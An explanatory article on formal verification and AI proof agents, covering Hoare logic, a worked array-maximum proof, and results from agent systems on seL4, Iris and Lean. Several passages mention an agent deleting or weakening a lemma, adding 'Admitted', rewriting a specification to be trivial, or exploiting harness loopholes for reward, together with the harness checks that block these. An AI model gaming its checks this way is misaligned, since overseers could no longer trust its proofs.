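# Formal verification agents: AI systems that prove properties of software and hardware

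## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or circuit does what someone requires of it. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. For decades afterwards, human specialists wrote the proofs. By 2025 a general-purpose AI coding agent could do part of the work, which surprised the specialist who tried one and described the results in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, published by the verification company Galois. A formal verification agent is an AI system that writes a proof, has a separate and much simpler program check it, and revises the proof until the check succeeds.

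Proving a program correct involves four things that are easy to confuse. The *program* is the code that runs. The *specification* states in a formal language what the program must do. The *proof* is a chain of logical steps showing that the program meets the specification. The *proof checker* is a small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof.

*L4.Verified*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, compares the specification to a contract. A customer writes down exactly what the software must do, and the developers prove that it does that. If the customer wrote something she did not mean, the proof shows only that the software does what she wrote.

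### Finding a proof and checking one

A fully formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) prints a complete proof for a small program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. The proof has twelve lines, with a justification beside each. Line 12 is justified by applying the rule for running two pieces of program in sequence to lines 5 and 11. To check it, a reader looks up those two lines and confirms that the rule produces line 12. This requires no understanding of division, so a machine can do it too. Hoare describes his axiom for assignment as a purely syntactic pattern, and it is easy to check whether text fits a pattern.

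Writing the twelve lines is harder than checking them. Someone had to find the equation x = r + y × q as the fact to carry through the proof, and there is no rule for finding it. If each line had only ten plausible continuations, there would be a trillion candidate proofs of that length, but checking any one of them would still mean reading only twelve lines. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark compares this to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that what you are holding is a needle. He says 300 lines of Python are enough for a proof checker.

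This asymmetry is why an untrusted AI may write the proof. A wrong proof fails the check and wastes only time. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which proposes basing AI safety on such proofs, stresses that the result of the check doesn't depend on the aims of the AI that produced the proof. The idea goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it behaves well, so the recipient can check the proof instead of trusting the sender.

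The specification has no such protection. An AI that could rewrite it could replace it with one that is trivial to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want humans to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance, and let AI write the code and proof.

### A worked example: the largest element of an array

The following program, adapted from University at Buffalo's *array max*, finds the largest element of an array *a* of *n* integers, a[0] to a[n−1].

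```
m := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

The variable *m* holds the largest element seen so far, and *i* is the position of the next element to check. When the loop stops, *m* is the answer.

A specification has two parts. The *precondition* is what must be true before the program starts, and here it is n ≥ 1: the array is not empty. An empty array has no largest element, and the opening line would read an element that does not exist. The *postconditions* are what must be true at the end:

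- **Bound:** m ≥ a[k] for every k from 0 to n−1.
- **Membership:** m = a[k] for at least one k from 0 to n−1.

The specification needs both postconditions. A program that returned some enormous number would satisfy the bound, and a program that always returned a[0] would satisfy membership. Membership is easy to omit; for example, a university exercise by Wang (2017) on this same loop requires only the bound. Together, the two postconditions leave exactly one right answer. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a sample file for the verification language Dafny, includes a proof that any two numbers satisfying both postconditions for the same array are equal.

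A precondition has to exclude any input that the code handles incorrectly. In a version of the exercise from RISC, a research institute in Linz, the program starts from m := 0, and the precondition also requires that no element is negative. Without that requirement the program would be wrong, because given the array −5, −3 it would return 0, which is not an element.

Hoare's notation ties the pieces together. The expression {P} C {Q}, now known as a Hoare triple, means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. (Hoare himself put the braces around the program and wrote P{Q}R.) The claim to prove about the example is

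{n ≥ 1} *the program above* {bound and membership}.

Each construct of the programming language has a rule for deriving triples. The rule for assignment works backwards. Whatever must be true of x after x := f must be true of f before it. For i ≤ n to hold after i := i + 1, i + 1 ≤ n must hold before. Applying the rule repeatedly is a mechanical process that turns a question about running code into a question of logic.

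Loops are where it stops being mechanical. The program may go round its loop no times or a billion times, depending on the array, and nobody can write out a proof for each length. The way round this is a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds when the loop begins and that every pass through the loop preserves. For this program the invariant has three clauses:

- 1 ≤ i ≤ n;
- m ≥ a[k] for every k from 0 to i−1;
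- m = a[k] for at least one k from 0 to i−1.

In words, *m* is the correct answer for the part of the array that the program has already looked at. Three proof obligations remain.

*The invariant holds at the start.* After the two opening assignments, m is a[0] and i is 1. The range from 0 to i−1 contains only 0, so the invariant's clauses reduce to 1 ≤ 1 ≤ n, a[0] ≥ a[0] and a[0] = a[0]. The first follows from the precondition n ≥ 1, and the other two are always true.

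*Each step preserves it.* Assume that the invariant holds and that i < n, so the loop runs again. If a[i] > m, the program sets m to a[i], which is larger than the old m and therefore larger than every earlier element. If a[i] ≤ m, the program leaves m unchanged, and m is still at least as large as every element up to and including a[i]. In both cases, m is now the largest of elements 0 to i. The program then adds 1 to i, and since i was less than n, the new i is at most n.

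*The invariant implies the postconditions when the loop ends.* The loop stops when i < n is false, so i ≥ n. The invariant includes i ≤ n, so i = n. Substituting n for i turns the invariant's other two clauses into exactly the bound and membership postconditions.

None of the three obligations depends on how many times the loop runs, so a short argument covers arrays of every length. If the code has a mistake, at least one obligation can't be proved. For example, if the programmer had written `while i < n − 1`, the loop could stop with i = n − 1. The invariant would then cover every element except the last, and the obligation for the end of the loop couldn't be proved.

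Because of the words "and C finishes", the triple is true of any program that never finishes. If y is 0, for example, Hoare's division program subtracts zero forever, yet the theorem about it still holds. To prove that a loop finishes, one adds a *variant*, a natural number that gets smaller on every pass. In the maximum program, n − i works because it starts at n − 1, drops by one each time and cannot go below zero.

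Course slides from Harvey Mudd College describe finding an invariant as a creative process that people generally cannot automate. In *Loop invariants*, Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012) treat an invariant as a generalised form of the postcondition. The example fits this description, since the invariant's main clauses are the postconditions with i in place of n. Their findings are somewhat more encouraging than the slides. They worked through 21 algorithms, including sorting, searching and arithmetic, and found that the invariants follow standard patterns, though they grant that many programmers still find it hard to come up with them.

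### Testing, static analysis and model checking

Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the tester expected. An array of four 32-bit integers has 2^128 possible values, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take around 10^22 years. This is the reason for computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's well-known remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that Dijkstra knew this was not quite true, because trying every input is a proof when a function has a small finite set of them.

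In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) says his basic mistake was to set proof up in opposition to testing, when each adds evidence that the other lacks. He had expected tests to become useless as programs grew, and had overlooked that strict testing weeds out careless programmers. At Microsoft, he found developers filling their code with assertions of the sort he had invented for proofs, and using them to catch errors during overnight test runs.

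Static analysis examines the text of a program without running it. Static bug-finding tools look for operations that would be errors in any program, such as reading past the end of an array. They work without a specification, so they cannot check whether *m* is the largest element. Many also report errors that do not exist. Hoare thought that proof, wherever it is possible, takes less work than dealing with many false alarms one by one.

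Model checking is closer to proof. A model checker explores every state that a system can reach and checks whether a property holds in each. If the property fails, it returns the sequence of steps that led to the failure. The user does not have to supply invariants. The difficulty is that the number of states multiplies with every variable. A model checker could confirm the maximum program for all arrays of up to four small numbers, whereas the argument above covers every length. Circuits have finitely many states, which is why the method took hold in hardware. Furia and colleagues see the main attraction of such techniques as their ability to work on programs without annotations. They hold that the annotated style remains the method of choice for proving that a program meets a complete specification, at least for programs built from assignments and loops.

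### What the tools need from their users

People prove real programs correct with tools rather than writing proofs line by line as Hoare did. These tools fall into two families, which differ mostly in how much the human or agent has to supply.

An *automated program verifier*, such as Dafny, Verus, F* or SPARK, takes code with annotations. The user writes the preconditions and postconditions, an invariant for each loop and, where the tool cannot infer it, a variant. The tool uses rules like the one for assignment to compute the proof obligations, then passes them to a logic solver, a program that automatically settles statements in a restricted logical language. For the maximum program, the user has to add little more than the three clauses of the invariant. In Debian's file, the proof that the answer is unique has an empty body, with a comment that Dafny finds the proof without help. The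 guide to Dafny says that the tool replaces the burden of writing bug-free code with that of writing bug-free annotations, which are shorter. When the solver fails to prove an obligation, the user has to work out whether it is false or just too hard for the solver. If it is too hard, the user adds intermediate assertions or lemmas until the proof succeeds.

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, requires much more work from the user, who has to define the program and the specification in the tool's own logic and then direct the proof step by step. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo et al., 2026) describes the process as a series of proof states. Each state consists of the goals still to prove and a context of assumptions and definitions. The user changes the state by typing a command called a *tactic*, which may simplify a goal, split it into several or prove it outright. The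 proof is complete when no goals remain. For the step obligation above, the goal would be that the invariant holds after one more pass, and the context would contain the invariant and i < n. One tactic splits the goal into the cases a[i] > m and a[i] ≤ m, and a few more prove each case by arithmetic.

Proof assistants take more labour than logic solvers but can handle more general statements. Galois illustrates the trade-off with two extremes. Logic solvers accept only simple statements, but they are predictable enough that Amazon runs one a billion times a day in the access controls of its storage service. Proof assistants can express Fermat's Last Theorem, but they have a reputation for being hard even for clever people. The two families overlap, since Lean also has tactics that search for a proof automatically, but these help only with a limited range of problems.

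Galois adds that proving theorems is only part of using a proof assistant. The user also has to decide which concepts the theory needs, express them in the tool's language, break large theorems into lemmas, and find out why the tool rejected something. In the specialist's trial, more than 60 per cent of the Lean code was definitions. A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to read the definitions to see whether they are right.

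### The undecidability objection

An old objection to formal verification is that computability theory rules it out. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

The maximum example shows why. Suppose a procedure could decide, for any program, whether it always stops and returns the largest element of its array. Take an arbitrary program X, and build a new program that runs X, discards its output and then runs the loop above. The new program meets the specification exactly when X stops. The procedure could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved no procedure can do.

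The theorem is correct, but it concerns a single procedure that must give the right answer for every program. Engineers work on one particular program, which they can usually change. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) advised programmers to "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand" rather than write a program first and look for a proof afterwards. Under this approach, if nobody can find an invariant for a loop, the programmer rewrites the loop. Tegmark and Omohundro also think it is often better to create code and proof together. The objection doesn't apply to proof checking either, because the checker is given a finished proof and doesn't have to search for one.

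The reply works best for new code. Someone verifying an old program starts with whatever loops the original programmers wrote, and may have to restructure the code before proving anything. Undecidability also shows up in practice when a solver runs out of time and returns no answer.

### Why the method stayed rare

In the same lecture, Dijkstra described a future in which, well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would build the most demanding systems of the day virtually free of bugs and with a few per cent of the labour they then required. Hoare had been more cautious in 1969. He called even his own twelve-line proof "excessively tedious" and did not expect proofs of serious programs to become common until much more powerful techniques existed. Privately, he expected no widespread industrial use before he retired, and there had been none when he retired in 1999.

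Hoare recalls that people in the field assumed for years that a fatal accident or expensive lawsuit would persuade software managers to adopt verification, but this did not happen. After a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers responded by testing more intensively, which was reasonable because a test that exercised the faulty code would have exposed the error. Industry finally became interested in verification because of hackers, who look for the weaknesses that no sensible test plan would reach.

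Proofs stayed out of ordinary software mainly because writing them by hand was too expensive. They often ran to many times the length of the code. Ahn and colleagues cite CertiKOS, a verified operating system with fewer than 7,000 lines of kernel code and nearly 200,000 lines of proof, a ratio of more than 28 to 1. seL4, with about 8,700 lines of C, also took experts years of work. Galois says the best results with proof assistants took very clever people years of very tedious labour. Such people are scarce and expensive, so few projects could justify the expense.

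## How an agent finds a proof

A proof agent replaces much of that labour with a loop of drafting, checking and revising. A wrong draft only wastes time, so the practical concerns are how many drafts the agent needs and how much it can learn from each rejection.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system that consists of little besides this loop. Aria runs Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a general programming tool with no built-in method for finding proofs. A *harness*, which is ordinary software surrounding the two, runs the checker, limits what the agent may change and passes errors back to it.

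### One lemma, step by step

For each lemma, Aria goes through these steps:

1. The harness gives the agent the name of a lemma. The agent opens the source file and reads the statement, the definitions behind it and the lemmas above it.
2. The agent writes a draft proof into the file. The harness inspects each edit first, and blocks it if it adds an import, an axiom or the command `Admitted`, which makes Rocq accept a lemma without a proof.
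3. At the end of the agent's turn, the harness runs Rocq on the file one proof step at a time. It stops any step that takes longer than 300 seconds, because some tactics run forever.
4. If a step fails, the harness returns the line number, Rocq's error message and the goal that was open at that line.
5. The agent revises the proof and submits it again.
6. The loop ends when Rocq accepts the proof and the harness confirms that the lemma is still there and unaltered. After 30 retries the harness gives up and records a failure.

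Step 6 has to check the lemma because the agent can edit the file. Kan and colleagues point out that an agent could delete the lemma or weaken its statement, and the file would still compile.

Their example of a rejection concerns the statement that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The following proof makes the mistake they describe:

```
1  Lemma swap (P Q : Prop) : P /\ Q -> Q /\ P.
2  Proof.
3    intros [HP HQ].
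4    split.
5    - exact HP.
6    - exact HQ.
7  Qed.
```

Line 3 assumes that P and Q both hold and names the two assumptions HP and HQ. Line 4 splits the goal into its halves, Q first and then P. Line 5 offers the assumption P as a proof of Q, so Rocq stops there, and the agent receives a report along these lines:

```
Line 5: The term "HP" has type "P"
        while it is expected to have type "Q".
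Open goal:
   HP : P
   HQ : Q
   ------
   Q
```

The open goal is Q, and the list above it contains HQ, an assumption that proves exactly that. The agent swaps the two names:

```
5    - exact HQ.
6    - exact HP.
```

Rocq now accepts the proof. If it had reported only that the proof failed, the agent would have had to guess which step was wrong.

The agent keeps the same conversation through all its attempts at a lemma, so it can see what it has already tried. It continues that conversation for up to five more lemmas in the file, since neighbouring lemmas tend to share definitions and proof ideas. Then it starts a new conversation, because a long history slows the model down. Once Rocq accepts a proof, another agent shortens it and edits it to match the library's style, and Rocq checks each rewrite.

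### When a logic solver does the proving

With an automated program verifier such as Dafny or Verus, the agent follows the same loop but edits annotations instead of proof steps. For the program from the previous section that finds the largest element of an array, the agent might supply only two clauses of the invariant, 1 ≤ i ≤ n and m ≥ a[k] for every k from 0 to i−1. The solver can then prove that m is at least as large as every element, but not that m is itself an element, because the invariant doesn't require it to be. The verifier returns the postcondition it could not prove and its location in the code. The agent adds the third clause, that m equals some a[k] the program's loop has already passed, and the solver proves all the obligations.

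A solver-based verifier gives less informative feedback than a proof assistant. Rocq stops at a particular step and shows what is left to prove, whereas a solver that fails to prove an obligation doesn't show where the proof went wrong. An agent can narrow down the cause by inserting assertions, which are statements that the verifier must prove at a chosen point in the code. If the solver proves an assertion halfway through a loop body but still fails at the end, the problem lies between those two points. Sometimes adding the assertion fixes the failure, because the solver can use it as an intermediate step in the proof.

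Models could fill in such annotations fairly early. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, cites DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs. When DafnyBench came out, the best model on it, Claude 3 Opus, supplied working annotations for 68 per cent of the programs, and later models have done substantially better. Models took longer to become good at writing proofs for proof assistants.

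### Choosing one step at a time

Earlier systems for proof assistants used the model for a narrower task than Aria does. COPRA (2024) prompted a language model for one tactic at a time and backtracked when an attempt failed. Rango (2025) also predicted single steps, after retrieving relevant material for the model. Baldur (2023), which worked in Isabelle, used a model to write a whole proof and then repair it using the error message. PALM (2024) also used a model to write a whole proof, but repaired it with fixed symbolic rules.

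Such systems proved between about 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems in various Rocq collections. According to Kan and colleagues, ASTactic, from 2019, proved 12.2 per cent of 13,137 theorems, Rango proved 32.0 per cent of 10,396, and PALM proved 40.4 per cent of 10,842. COPRA proved 48.3 per cent, but was tested on only 118 theorems. Hardly any of the theorems involved concurrent programs, which are among the hardest to verify.

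*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds proofs step by step, and tests it on the Isabelle proofs of seL4. The system searches a tree in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a proof step that leads from one state to another. The search succeeds when it reaches a state with no goals left to prove.

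A small language model proposes 128 candidate steps from a given state, and Isabelle runs each of them. Many fail, often because the model has cited a lemma that doesn't exist. Ordinary software then tries to repair the failed steps. It either replaces an unknown lemma with the existing lemmas that have the most similar names, or keeps the lemmas and replaces the tactic with a more common one.

Next the system discards any state with a known counterexample, because its goal cannot be proved. Isabelle has tools that look for counterexamples by testing random values or searching small models. The system also drops states equivalent to ones it has already seen. For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2 per cent led to duplicate states, and 52.3 per cent of the remaining states had counterexamples, which left about a quarter of the total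 to explore.

The system ranks the surviving states by how confident the model was in the steps that led to them. If steps a₀ to a₍L−1₎ lead through states s₀ to s₍L−1₎, the score of the resulting state is

score = [log p(a₀ | s₀) + … + log p(a₍L−1₎ | s₍L−1₎)] / L,

where p is the probability that the model gave to each step. Without the division by L, the search would favour short proofs, since every extra step makes the sum more negative. The system expands up to five of the best states in each round. If the search fails, it hands the 16 best states to Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that sends a goal to external automatic provers and converts any proof they find into an Isabelle step.

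He and colleagues report that the system proved 77.6 per cent of the theorems that were still valid in their test sets, compared with 40.3 per cent for Sledgehammer alone. (Their counts of 2,167 solved and 692 unsolved theorems give 75.8 per cent.) Long proofs were the main obstacle. The system proved around 20 per cent of the 393 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

The training mattered most. He and colleagues cut the human proofs of 26,081 other seL4 theorems into 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the step that followed it, and trained the model to predict the step. With tree search, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B proved none of the test theorems before this training and, without Sledgehammer, 59.8 per cent after it. DeepSeek v3.2, a much larger general model, proved 5.5 per cent of a sample unaided. Tree search, retrieval of similar steps and lemmas, and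 Sledgehammer together raised that to 52.0 per cent, compared with 70.0 per cent for the trained system.

He and colleagues also estimate that the system saves 79.8 per cent of the effort of writing proofs, but this figure is too high. Almost all of it comes from theorems that the system proves unaided, and each counts as a full saving whether the human proof took one line or fifty. Measured in lines, the system replaced 36.2 per cent of the human proofs. It also did little to help people finish the proofs it could not find alone. When the researchers supplied the first half of every human proof, the completion rate rose only from 77.6 to 79.2 per cent.

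### Writing the whole proof from a trained model

Tree search in a project like seL4 is slow because Isabelle has to run every candidate step, and in one part of the project a single step can take more than a minute. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoReal, which writes a complete proof in one pass without running candidate steps in Isabelle. After each step, it adds a sentence explaining what the step does to the goal. Its model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, first wrote such explanations for about 200,000 steps of seL4 proofs and was then trained on the steps and explanations together. The explanations are meant to keep track of the proof state, so that the model doesn't have to get it from Isabelle.

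AutoReal generates up to 256 separate attempts at a theorem, which counts as proved if Isabelle accepts one of them. It never reads an error message, so strictly it is a proof generator rather than a proof agent. It proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67 per cent), compared with 37.12 per cent when limited to five attempts each. Going from 128 attempts to 256 added less than two percentage points, so more attempts of the same kind would not have helped much.

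The researchers also gave AutoReal the definitions and lemmas used in the human proof of each theorem. On a subset of 105 theorems, this help raised the number proved from 24 to 57 for the trained model and from one to six for the untrained model. Knowing which lemmas to use is a large part of proving a theorem in a project of this size.

The tree search's higher success rate, 77.6 per cent against AutoReal's 51.67, doesn't show that it is the better prover, because the tests differed. He and colleagues tested the tree search on a random selection of theorems from across seL4 and on three parts of the project kept out of training. Zhang and colleagues tested AutoReal on every theorem in one important file from each of the ten categories of seL4 proofs, and its success rate ranged from 28 to 72 per cent among the categories with more than ten theorems. The tree search had to find its own lemmas,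 while AutoReal received them. Their budgets aren't directly comparable either, because the tree search generates single steps and AutoReal generates complete proofs.

Results for an older system, Selene, show how much such choices matter. Its developers reported that it proved 27.06 per cent of 340 seL4 theorems with GPT-4. When He and colleagues ran the method with GPT-4o on their own set of theorems, it proved 5.6 per cent of them.

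### Leaving the strategy to a coding agent

Kan and colleagues built Aria without training a model or writing a search procedure. They tested it mainly on Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. Iris is a form of separation logic, which lets one reason about separate regions of memory independently, and its proofs are notoriously hard. They say a single lemma can take an expert hours or days because the proof must cover every way threads can interleave.

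They deleted every finished lemma proof in the four core modules and kept the statements. The agent had no network access or version history from which to recover the deleted text. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79.2 per cent of them at the first attempt. Lemmas needed 0.51 retries on average and at most 28 of the 30 allowed. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma, and the longest lemma took 4.7 hours. The experiments ran on a flat-rate subscription, so there is no price per proof to compare with an expert's wages.

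Aria also proved all 217 lemmas from RustBelt, an Iris project that proves parts of the Rust programming language's standard library safe. It proved all 318 theorems in *reglang*, a library about regular languages in which earlier learned provers had proved barely one theorem in eight. In Lean, it proved 72 lemmas from three Iris files that volunteers had not yet translated from Rocq.

The logs show the agent making decisions that earlier systems had fixed in advance, such as which lemma to apply, how to divide a goal and when to abandon an approach. It often began by looking for a similar lemma nearby and adapting its proof. Access to the project files may explain much of the agent's success. When He and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro to prove a seL4 theorem that an expert can prove in three steps, both failed, even after several rounds of error messages. They misused a project-specific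 tactic and cited lemmas that do not exist. The prompt shown in the paper contains the theorem but no project files, whereas an agent with access to the library can look up lemma names.

Kan and colleagues never ran an older search procedure with Opus 4.7, so their results don't quite establish their conclusion that hand-built search strategies are unnecessary and even limiting. The gap between Aria and Rango reflects a newer model as well as a different design. Their own comparison shows that the model matters. On 40 lemmas with short proofs, the open model Kimi K2.6 also proved everything, though it took about seven times as long. Elsewhere in the library, it often failed on lemmas that needed more than about fifty lines, while Opus 4.7 could write correct proofs of over two hundred lines.

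### Tree search and the plain loop with the same model

Yao provides the missing comparison on a different kind of task, in which the model has to write both a program and its proof for each of 423 specifications in Lean. GPT-5.4 first had five tries at each one. After a failed try, it received a fresh prompt containing its last submission and the errors. It solved 24.6 per cent of the specifications.

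Yao then let the same model reason before answering, keep one continuous conversation and search Lean's mathematical library for lemmas. It solved 60.3 per cent within ten calls to the model and 95.0 per cent within fifty. Since the three changes were made together, their separate effects can't be measured from this experiment. The agent used most of its calls to look up lemmas and submitted fewer proofs on average than the five-try version had allowed, so extra attempts at the checker don't explain the result at ten calls.

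On the 62 hardest tasks, which concern arithmetic on very large numbers, GPT-5.4 had solved only 20 after twenty calls, but it solved 22 more in the next ten. Yao suggests that an agent tends to keep extending the first strategy it tried, and makes progress only when it drops that strategy. This was a reason to expect tree search to do better still, since pursuing several strategies at once should avoid the delay.

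So Yao built a search that the model itself directs. A parent agent suggests up to four strategies, and a subagent follows each for up to five calls, then reports what it tried and what blocked it. The parent can adopt a partial proof as the new starting point, return to an earlier one, or start new subagents with better guidance. With fifty calls in total, this design solved 67.8 per cent of problems, compared with 95.0 per cent for the plain loop. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini also did worse with the search, solving 49.6 per cent compared with 57.0 per cent with the plain loop.

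A later version, which branches from a subagent's entire conversation instead of its partial proof, did better. It solved a wider range of medium-difficulty tasks than the plain loop and used fewer tokens (the units of text providers charge for), but the plain loop still did better on the hardest tasks. Yao's explanation is that hard problems benefit from uninterrupted work. For a strong model, then, the evidence supports Kan and colleagues on what the plain loop can prove, but less so on its cost.

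### Could the model have remembered the proofs?

The Iris proofs are public, so Opus 4.7 was probably trained on them. If it was reproducing them from memory, its result of 4,257 out of 4,257 is little evidence that it can prove anything new.

Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, Aria's proofs differ from the originals. They do not say how they measured this, and different text is weak evidence against memorization. Someone who remembers the idea of a proof can write it in new words, and the idea is usually the hard part. Cutting off the network stops the agent from looking up a proof, but does not remove what the model learned in training.

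The Lean lemmas are meant as a more direct answer to the objection, since no Lean proofs of them existed to memorise. But they restate algebra that had already been proved in Rocq as part of Iris. The model may have translated an argument it had already learned, which is useful but takes less skill than finding one. The lemmas were also the easiest of Aria's four test sets, with 90.3 per cent proved at the first attempt.

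Other evidence counts against pure recitation. The reglang proofs are public too, yet earlier provers failed on seven in eight of them. Mistral-7B could prove nothing in seL4 before He and colleagues trained it, although seL4's proofs had been public for years. Training on a library once evidently does not enable a small model to reproduce it, but larger models retain more, so this evidence is weaker for them. He and colleagues also measured low similarity between their system's proofs and the human ones, and it fell as proofs grew longer. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.55 per cent of AutoReal's proofs differed from the originals, but those proofs averaged only about two steps each.

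Aria needed at least one correction on about a fifth of the Iris lemmas. This is perhaps the best evidence that it was working out the proofs, because a model reproducing a memorized proof that fits the library should succeed on the first try. None of these experiments shows how much memorization helped. Measuring that would require a library written after the model's training ended, with arguments that appear nowhere else.

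### What the experts had already supplied

Even if memory played no part, Aria had a lot to start from. Experts had chosen every definition and stated every lemma, ordering them so that each follows from what comes before. Every Iris lemma on the list already had a proof that Rocq accepted, so the agent never had to check whether a statement was false. The imports were also right, so the harness could forbid new ones.

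Someone verifying new software has none of this. They have to decide what the lemmas should be, and many first attempts are false, or true but useless. Definitions made up most of the Lean code in the Galois trial, whereas Aria did not have to write any definitions.

Judging by Aria's results, much of the difficulty lies in choosing the lemmas. The three Rocq modules that the Lean test is based on contain 49 lemmas, and Aria proved 75.5 per cent of them at the first attempt. The Lean version divides the same algebra into 72 smaller lemmas, and Aria proved 90.3 per cent of those at the first attempt. The change of language may explain some of the improvement, but Kan and colleagues attribute it to the smaller lemmas.

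It is also unclear how many nearby human-written proofs the agent could imitate. Kan and colleagues write in one place that only the proof under test was missing from the file, and in another that the target proofs were. If the surrounding proofs were still there, the agent, which tends to adapt similar proofs, had expert examples to copy, as a newcomer to an established project would. Either way, Aria shows that an agent can fill in the proofs of a well-designed library in a few minutes per lemma. Designing the library is a separate problem, and Kan and colleagues name writing specifications as their natural next step.

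### Training on the checker's verdicts

In Aria and in Yao's loop, the checker's verdict affects only the current conversation and does not change the model. Developers can also use verdicts to train the model through reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. For proofs, the reward is usually 1 if the checker accepts the finished proof and 0 if it does not.

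In one simple version, *expert iteration*, the model attempts a large set of theorems, and the developers train it on the proofs that pass the checker. The improved model then attempts the set again and proves some theorems it missed before, which adds new proofs to the training data for the next round.

When a model is trained with a proof checker, the checker grades its output. For most other kinds of writing, developers must pay people to judge the output or train a second model to imitate their judgement, and a model can learn to score well with either without being right. A proof checker costs little to run, and its results are consistent and don't depend on style. The method also needs only statements to prove, not human proofs to copy. That matters in software verification, where He and colleagues regard the shortage of training data as one of the two main obstacles.

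A reward for passing the proof checker gives no credit for a failed proof, however close it came. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem, the probability of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23 per cent. On a theorem far beyond the model, every attempt scores zero and training has nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore try to supply theorems of graded difficulty, so that some are always just within reach. The reward also reinforces anything else that gets past the checker, including output that exploits a loophole in the harness.

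Yao traces this approach from early work at OpenAI to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined it with tree search. AlphaProof was part of the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Most systems in this line of work prove mathematics. The two seL4 systems learned from human proofs instead, although He and colleagues suggest adding their system's successful searches to its training data. General models such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 have since made special training look less necessary, at least when cost doesn't matter. He and colleagues still see a use for small trained models, which can cheaply propose thousands of steps while a larger model plans the proof.

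## The properties proved of software

When a checker accepts an agent's proof, the user learns that one statement about the program is true. These statements vary widely in how much they guarantee. A program proved never to crash may still return wrong answers, and one that always returns the right answer may leak a password.

### Absence of run-time errors

The weakest property in common use is freedom from run-time errors. A program has it if, for every input its precondition allows, it never divides by zero, overflows a number, reads outside an array or does anything else that the language leaves undefined. *Memory safety* is the part of this property that requires every read and write to fall inside a piece of memory that the program has allocated and not yet released.

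The rules of the language serve as the specification, so nobody has to write one. In the program that finds the largest element of an array, a verifier generates an obligation to prove that i lies between 0 and n−1 in the expression a[i]. The loop condition i < n and the first clause of the invariant, 1 ≤ i ≤ n, are enough to prove it. The proof does not use the clauses about *m*, so a program that always returned a[0] would also pass.

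Some languages enforce much of this automatically. The Rust compiler rejects code that it cannot show to be memory-safe, except in blocks that the programmer marks `unsafe`. According to Lean's developers, such blocks account for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. A team at Google is building Anneal, a tool that lets programmers state in Lean what an unsafe block relies on and prove that it holds.

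### Functional correctness

A program is functionally correct if, for every input the precondition allows, it returns a result that the specification allows. It must therefore have no run-time errors on those inputs, since a program that crashes returns no result. People usually reserve the term for specifications that cover everything a user expects of the result, as the bound and membership postconditions do for a program that finds the largest element.

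Many proved statements cover only part of what a program should do. An AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. Pant (2026) reports in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that the proof is 32,000 lines long. Yet a pair of programs that both return their input unchanged would satisfy the same requirement. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that compressed files are smaller or that other zlib programs can read them, and any evidence for those properties has to come from tests.

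### Refinement

An operating system is meant to run indefinitely, so it has no final result for a postcondition to describe. Its specification is instead a simpler system, with abstract states and a set of permitted steps. The real system *refines* the abstract one if every externally visible behaviour of the real system is also a behaviour of the abstract one.

Suppose the abstract description of a scheduler is "run any thread that is ready". The code keeps the ready threads in a queue and runs the first. To prove refinement, one chooses a relation R between abstract and concrete states, in this case that the queue contains exactly the threads in the abstract set. Two obligations follow:

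- R relates the two starting states.
- If R relates an abstract state a to a concrete state c, and the code can step from c to c′, then the abstract system can take a step with the same visible effect from a to some a′, and R relates a′ to c′.

By induction, every run of the code, however long, matches a run of the abstract system. R has the same role in this proof as the invariant has in a proof about a loop, and someone also has to invent it.

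If the code refines a design and the design refines the specification, then the code refines the specification, so a team can replace one very long proof with several shorter ones. A statement that holds for every run of the specification also holds for every run of the code, so the team can prove it about the specification, which is smaller, without proving it again for the code.

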